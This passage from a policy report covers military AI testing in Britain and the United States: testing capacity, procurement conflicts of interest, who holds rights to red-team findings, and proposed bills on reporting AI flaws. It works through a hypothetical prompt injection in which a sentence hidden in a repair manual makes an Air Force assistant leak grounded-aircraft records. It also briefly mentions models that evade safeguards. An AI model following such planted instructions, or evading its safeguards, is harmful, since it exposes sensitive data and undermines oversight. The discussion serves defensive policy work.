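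The armed forces are much less self-sufficient. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in testing generally, but called the ministry's ability to check AI "nascent". Several said outside companies were "critical". The study was meant to help the British testing industry grow, and some interviewees work in that industry, so its support for outside testers should be discounted somewhat. But officials also described the ministry's weaknesses, and JSP 936 was written with the expectation that staff will need outside help.

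The ministry has its own Experimentation and Trials Unit, and Dstl leads the Defence AI Centre's scientific work. Dstl also contracts out some research. Stotles' *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI Systems* reproduces a notice for one such task, which was to study whether methods for explaining a vision model's decisions could also expose its weaknesses.

Two civilian efforts could help. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024, brings together public bodies and universities, but it mainly does research rather than checking equipment for the army. The AI Security Institute, part of the science department (DSIT), tests frontier models. It also buys expertise, as DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows. The title refers to what models could do in hacking or without supervision.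 Like the American tests of frontier models, this work assesses how dangerous a model is, not how well it does a particular military job.

Britain is adding more civilian capacity for AI testing. A notice on Find a Tender (2026) records a £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement, which will develop better tests and support companies that sell them. For now, an army project without its own AI experts would probably have to hire a company.

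### The risks of a small market

The ministry received 49 bids for its five contracts in December 2025, but it is unclear how many of the bidders could test AI well. Britain has no certification scheme for AI testers, and officials told Karner and colleagues that they struggled to judge the quality of what companies offered. Work on secret systems requires security clearances, which further limits the choice of companies.

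The available companies may also have the wrong skills. Public-sector interviewees said that many testers concentrated on frontier AI, whereas the ministry needs checks on a wider range of systems. The American market has the same gap. Advai is an exception because of its work on printed patterns, which gives the ministry a reason to keep working with it.

Small companies find defense work risky because a pilot project may not lead to a longer contract. Many will need private investors, and some will eventually sell to a larger firm. Mindgard already has headquarters in London and Boston, according to UKTN's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises £22m to scale AI security platform* (2026). If an American company bought a tester the ministry relied on, the new owner might also develop models, as Promptfoo's does, or American export controls might apply to the tools.

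The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block such a purchase or attach conditions, and AI is one of the fields where buyers of large stakes must notify the government. Conditions could protect the ministry's access to the tools, but staff could still leave.

An engineer who designed an Arena challenge could also join one of the competing suppliers and would then know which scenarios to prepare for. Because few people have experience in the field, a long ban on such moves would make it harder to recruit testers. The ministry could instead replace the affected scenarios whenever someone leaves, which would cost money but let staff change jobs freely.

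A British tester without access to an American commercial model's weights cannot examine them for a backdoor. It cannot trace the training data either, because the leading American developers do not publish complete lists of what they used. JSP 936 nevertheless requires teams to document the origin of all training data. It also makes a senior official in each part of the ministry responsible for ensuring that foreign AI meets British policy.

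The ministry could ask the developer for confidential access. If the developer refused, a team could choose a model with public weights, which a tester can at least inspect, or avoid using the commercial model for tasks where a hidden flaw would be dangerous. More testing without that access would reveal some faults but would not satisfy the rule on data.

### Conflicts of interest under British law

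The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, mainly concerns fairness between bidders. A public body must look for conflicts of interest before it opens a competition, assess them in writing and keep the assessment up to date. A conflict exists if a minister, anyone acting for the buyer or anyone who influences the decision has a personal, professional or financial interest in the purchase. If a conflict gives one bidder an unfair advantage that the buyer cannot remove, the buyer must exclude that bidder.

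The Act probably covers Advai's role in the Arena whenever the scores influence a purchase under the Act. Advai's slogan is also not quite accurate, because DASA credits Advai with a system that automatically retrains models in the field. If Advai sold this system to a supplier and then scored that supplier's model, it would be assessing its own work. There is no evidence that it has done so. If it did, the ministry could have Dstl score the model instead.

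Advai may also learn how up to 100 competing models fail, which would be valuable to a company that sells improvements. The ministry could bar Advai from selling to the entrants for a period after each contest.

The Act is less clear about a tester who has no part in choosing a supplier. For example, the ministry might hire a company to red-team a chatbot made by that company's owner. American rules classify this as impaired objectivity, but the British Act has no separate category for it. The Act also covers contract management, so it should apply if the test decides whether the ministry accepts the chatbot. It might not apply to a separate research project, because the Act exempts some research contracts and some national security contracts.

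The December 2025 contracts may not come under the Act, because the ministry used a notice type and procedure from the earlier regulations, which have their own, shorter rules on conflicts of interest. Under either law, the ministry could write a disclosure clause into each testing contract.

### Common standards with other allies

Britain is also paying for work on AI standards with Australia and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS security pact. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025) records a £180,000 contract for advice on an "AI Passport", a set of common standards for adding AI to military equipment. The contract ran from August 4, 2025, to March 31, 2026. The company was to advise on rules that several countries could use, rather than attack a particular model as in the British testing contracts.

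NATO is working on something similar. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which Britain supports, is developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

Common standards could ease the shortage of testers. If Australia accepted a British test of a vision model, it could spend its money on testing something else. But a flaw that the British tester missed would reach both militaries, and an enemy who found it could use it against either. The allies could reduce this risk by sharing the attacks used in the test and the raw results along with the certificate, and by having a second country repeat part of the test with its own cameras on its own terrain.

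## Who owns the flaws testers find, and a Senate reporting bill

Allies can share the attacks used in a test only if they have the right to pass them on. The same problem arises within one country whenever a tester finds a flaw. In the United States, the right to share that flaw depends largely on contract clauses and secrecy rules that predate chatbots.

Suppose a small vendor tests an Air Force AI assistant that answers questions about aircraft repairs. The assistant runs on a commercial language model that banks and hospitals also use. A tester hides a sentence in a parts manual, and when the assistant reads the manual, it shows the user which aircraft at other bases are out of service.

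Nobody owns this flaw itself. The law deals mainly with records of it, such as the hidden sentence, the leaked list and the vendor's report. The model's developer is probably best placed to fix the flaw but may have no right to see any of these records.

### What the vendor and the program office can keep

A defense contractor normally keeps ownership of the data and software it produces, and the government gets a license to use them. The Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets out the standard licenses. Under an ordinary contract for noncommercial work, the government gets unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the test. The Air Force could then give the hidden sentence to the developer or publish it, unless a secrecy rule prevented this. The vendor could also keep using it.

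The license is much narrower for small-business research contracts like HiddenLayer's. For 20 years from the award, the government may use the vendor's marked data internally but generally may not release it to outsiders without permission. This gives a small company time to sell an invention before larger competitors copy it. But an attack prompt from a 2023 contract would be protected until 2043, when hardly anyone will still be running the model it worked on.

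| How the office bought the test | Government's usual rights in the hidden sentence | Can the office give it to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noncommercial contract that specified the test | Unlimited | Yes |
| Small-business research contract | Internal use for 20 years, then any government purpose | Usually only with the vendor's permission |
| Commercial software or subscription | Those in the vendor's usual license | Depends on the license |
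| Other transaction agreement | Negotiated | Depends on the agreement |

The officials who drafted these clauses did not have AI models in mind. The clauses cover recorded technical information and software, so they apply to a written prompt or a test report but not to the weakness in the model's weights. If Air Force staff independently found the same weakness and wrote their own prompt, the vendor would have no claim to it.

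A generous license is also useless if the office never receives the records. A commercial dashboard might report 12 successful prompt injections without showing their text. The office then could not send the prompts to the developer or reuse them if it changed vendors.

In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope describes a newer Pentagon guide, from August 2025, that advises contracting officers on the rights they need to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems. The department usually asks for the data needed to install, operate and maintain a product and to train its users, but Trope notes that this does not normally include the right to upgrade it. Retraining a model to ignore the hidden sentence looks more like an upgrade than maintenance, so an office with only the usual rights would probably depend on the developer for that fix.

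Congress may widen the government's rights. The House and Senate defense bills for fiscal 2027 would both make "government purpose rights" the default in their right-to-repair provisions (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). These rights let the government share data with its contractors, but not for commercial use. The Senate version is narrower and does not address how the rights would apply to subcontractors and commercial suppliers, which include many testing firms. An attack prompt probably does not count as repair data, though an engineer would need it to check that a repair had worked.

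### Reusing an attack found on a military system

A vendor's attack library improves with every client. Once the hidden sentence is in the library, the vendor can try it the same night on every other customer's chatbot, including those at other military offices. The Air Force also benefits from attacks first found at a bank. If all military customers banned reuse, they would still benefit from attacks found at banks, but the vendor could not test one base's assistant for a weakness it had found at another base.

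Even for unclassified work, a common clause in defense contracts bars the contractor from releasing information about the contract to outsiders without the contracting officer's approval. The vendor's own engineers could study the hidden sentence, but adding it to software for other customers would arguably count as a release. The government can also mark details of a system's weaknesses as controlled unclassified information, which the vendor would have to keep on suitably protected computers. That may rule out its ordinary cloud library.

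Nondisclosure agreements can add limits. A developer might give the vendor special access to a model on condition that it keep all findings private, and the Air Force's consent would not release the vendor from that promise. Most of these private contracts follow general templates rather than AI-specific ones, and many define confidential information so broadly that a flaw in a model's weights would qualify.

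Classification is the strictest limit. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information about vulnerabilities in systems related to national security if the government owns or controls the information or a contractor produced it for the government. The order predates today's language models, but its wording is broad enough to include a flaw in a model's weights. If the Air Force classified the whole finding as secret, the vendor could not add it to its ordinary library, and the tester could not describe it to a colleague who lacked a clearance.

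When the vendor later tests a bank's chatbot that runs on the same model, a tester who knows about the Air Force finding cannot safely suggest the trick, but a colleague who has never heard of it may discover it and report it freely. A small vendor with only one red team might therefore do worse work for its commercial customers after taking on classified work.

An office can avoid much of this by treating the parts of the finding separately. The list of grounded aircraft is sensitive, and so is the fact that this assistant leaks it. The general trick of using instructions in a document to make the model show records from elsewhere may not be secret. The office could write this distinction into its classification guide before the test, then have the vendor rewrite each successful attack with invented names and documents. Someone at the office would have to check the rewritten attacks, because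 a prompt about tanker repairs could reveal what the assistant is for even without real names.

### Telling the developer and other users

The vendor can also run a rewritten attack on an unclassified copy of the commercial model, with invented repair records, to help find out who else is at risk. If the attack works there, the cause is probably in the weights or the developer's guardrails, and the banks and hospitals may have the same problem. If it works only on the Air Force assistant, the cause is probably the assistant's instructions or permissions, which the developer cannot change.

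No general rule requires the vendor or the Air Force to tell the developer about flaws that testers find. Defense contractors must already report within 72 hours any cyber incident on systems that hold certain defense information, but that rule was written for network intrusions. A flaw that a tester finds before anyone exploits it would not usually count as a cyber incident.

Other federal agencies can learn about a flaw more easily than non-federal customers can. Even the small-business license lets the Air Force share the vendor's data within the government, so the Navy could get the hidden sentence if it knew to ask and its staff had the necessary clearances. A bank has no such right and would depend on the developer's goodwill or its own contract.

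The Defense Cyber Crime Center also runs the Pentagon's vulnerability disclosure program. Since 2016 the program has let outsiders report weaknesses without fear of legal action by the department, as long as they follow its rules and get permission before publishing. It began with public websites and now covers all the department's publicly accessible systems. An outsider who tricked a public military chatbot could probably report the flaw through it. The program does not cover the repair assistant, which is not public, and a hired vendor would report to the program office instead. The disclosure program was also not designed for flaws in learned weights. If the department received a report of such a flaw, it could restrict what the chatbot may read, but it could not retrain a commercial developer's model.

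The government sometimes prefers to keep a flaw secret. For example, an intelligence agency might want to try the hidden sentence on a foreign military's copy of the same model. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle such cases. Under a charter published in 2017, agencies bring newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known to an interagency board, which weighs the benefit of a fix against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. The charter states a preference for disclosure in most cases.

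The charter fits ordinary software better than AI models. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, which could include a model's weights. But it excludes misuse of a product's available features, and following written instructions is an ordinary feature of a language model, so officials could argue either way about whether the charter covers the hidden sentence. Nondisclosure agreements can also limit what the government discloses under the charter, so a restrictive contract could prevent it from telling the developer about the flaw even if every agency on the board wanted to.

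### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, two senators proposed a reporting law written specifically for AI. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the 18-page Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to:

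- report national-security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report a vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of discovering that it is material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete

They would also have to describe their security measures, identify who has access to the weights, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. Banks presents the bill mainly as a defense against insiders and foreign spies, but the seven-day rule would clearly apply to a flaw in learned weights, unlike most of the older rules.

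The reporting duty falls on the developer, and a small firm that finds a flaw would not have to report it. HiddenLayer's two research contracts are far below the threshold. Scale AI might be covered through its $500 million agreement, depending on whether the threshold refers to a deal's ceiling or to the money obligated.

In the Air Force example, the vendor would report the hidden sentence to the program office under its contract. The developer's seven days to report would start only after the developer learned of the flaw and found it material. If a data license or classification stopped the office from telling the developer, the seven days would never start. Even a developer that heard about the flaw on day 3 could take 60 days to decide it was material and report it on day 70, apparently without missing the deadline.

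An earlier U.S. Senate bill from Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has a better test. Its seven-day deadline also starts to run when the developer discovers behavior that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", so a slow internal review would not postpone it. The bill also lists the government offices and officials that must receive each report, including the contracting officer, CDAO, US Cyber Command and the NSA's AI security center. The armed services committees would get a notice within seven days. The bill has no dollar threshold, but the reporting duty applies only to companies that develop or provide a frontier model, so a firm that only tests models would again be exempt.

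The Banks–Gillibrand bill would help the Pentagon most when someone outside the Pentagon finds a flaw first. If a bank's tester told the developer about the hidden sentence, the developer would have to tell the Pentagon within a week of judging it material. None of the duties Vincent describes would require anyone to warn the bank if the Air Force found the flaw first.

Extending the duty to small vendors would add little in this case, because the vendor already reports to the office that hired it. Giving the vendor permission to tell the developer would be more useful.

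There appears to be no public record of committee action on the bill. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, on its own or as part of a larger bill.

### Overlap with the 2027 defense authorization act

The obvious larger bill is the annual defense authorization act, and the House version already includes a reporting program for AI flaws. Draft text from May 2026 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one program for the whole department. It would cover any exploitable weakness that could seriously affect a mission or make a system behave in unintended ways, which would include the hidden sentence. An official would decide whether each report needs a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide response, someone would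 have to confirm that the planned fixes were in place before the system could stay in operational use.

This program would be more useful to a small vendor than the Senate bill. Contractors and subcontractors at any level could report flaws in good faith, and the department could not punish them based on the report alone. The program has no dollar threshold or fixed deadline, and the draft requires only "prompt" reporting.

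The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), points out that the draft leaves unclear who must report and offers contractors less protection than they may hope for. An office annoyed by a vendor's report could still choose another vendor next time and give a different reason. Early testing would suffer if contractors hesitated to show the government unfinished models, which Wiley suggests they may do if any flaw could trigger a report.

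The House passed a bill containing the program on July 22, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), though the program's wording may have changed since May. Jacobs and two colleagues introduced it again as a separate bill on August 31. The Banks–Gillibrand bill's guidance for contractors also has a House counterpart. Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026) would have the Pentagon give AI contractors of any size voluntary advice on insider threats. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

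The House passed the defense bill by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with a Senate committee's version. No final act appears to be public, and there is no public sign that negotiators have added the Banks–Gillibrand text. If both reporting schemes became law, a developer might have to report one flaw twice, to different officials and by different deadlines. Congress could avoid this by letting one report satisfy both.

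### Sharing flaws without helping attackers

Other proposals would share information beyond the Pentagon. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting program with common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. If the Air Force entered a cleaned-up version of the hidden sentence, a bank could learn about the problem without any link to the military. But a voluntary database would not override a nondisclosure agreement or a small vendor's data rights.

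Developers also worry that cooperation with competitors could look like collusion. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about certain threats in good faith. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the law already allows such sharing for cyber threats but has no comparable framework for risks specific to AI. Banks and Senator Adam Schiff have filed a similar provision as an amendment to the U.S. Senate defense bill. The safe harbor would make it easier for one developer to warn another that a trick works on many models, but would not require such warnings.

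Independent testers need a different kind of protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and not to close their accounts. Such a promise would help a researcher who finds the hidden sentence on a public chatbot, but it would do little for the Air Force's vendor, which is bound by its contract with the government. Federal law protects contractors' employees from reprisal for telling Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety, but not for telling the developer or the press.

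The main objection to wider sharing is that each additional recipient could leak or misuse the attack. Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each week of finding the hidden sentence on their own, and the developer needs four weeks to fix the flaw. If the Air Force tells only the developer, the chance that attackers find the sentence before the fix is about 8 percent. If the Air Force tells nobody and the flaw remains for a year, the chance is about 65 percent. If the Air Force tells the developer and also sends the exact sentence to 50 customers at the start, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent.

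With these numbers, secrecy is the worst choice for defense, and telling everyone at once is much worse than telling the developer first. The developer can still warn customers early without revealing the attack. For example, it could advise them to stop the model from reading outside documents until the fix is ready, and release the details later.

It is harder to decide when a flaw in the weights counts as fixed. A software patch can remove a faulty line of code completely, but retraining might only cut the hidden sentence's success rate from 40 percent to 2 percent. Publishing the sentence would then give attackers a trick that still worked once in 50 tries. A classified network that receives updates every few months might also still be running the vulnerable version long after banks had replaced it.

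This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the flaw from the developer. An Air Force contract could let the vendor send the developer a cleaned-up version of the attack after ten days unless the office objects in writing with a reason. It could also bar the vendor from publishing the attack until the Air Force has updated its own copies, with a final date so that a single server left without the update would not delay publication indefinitely.
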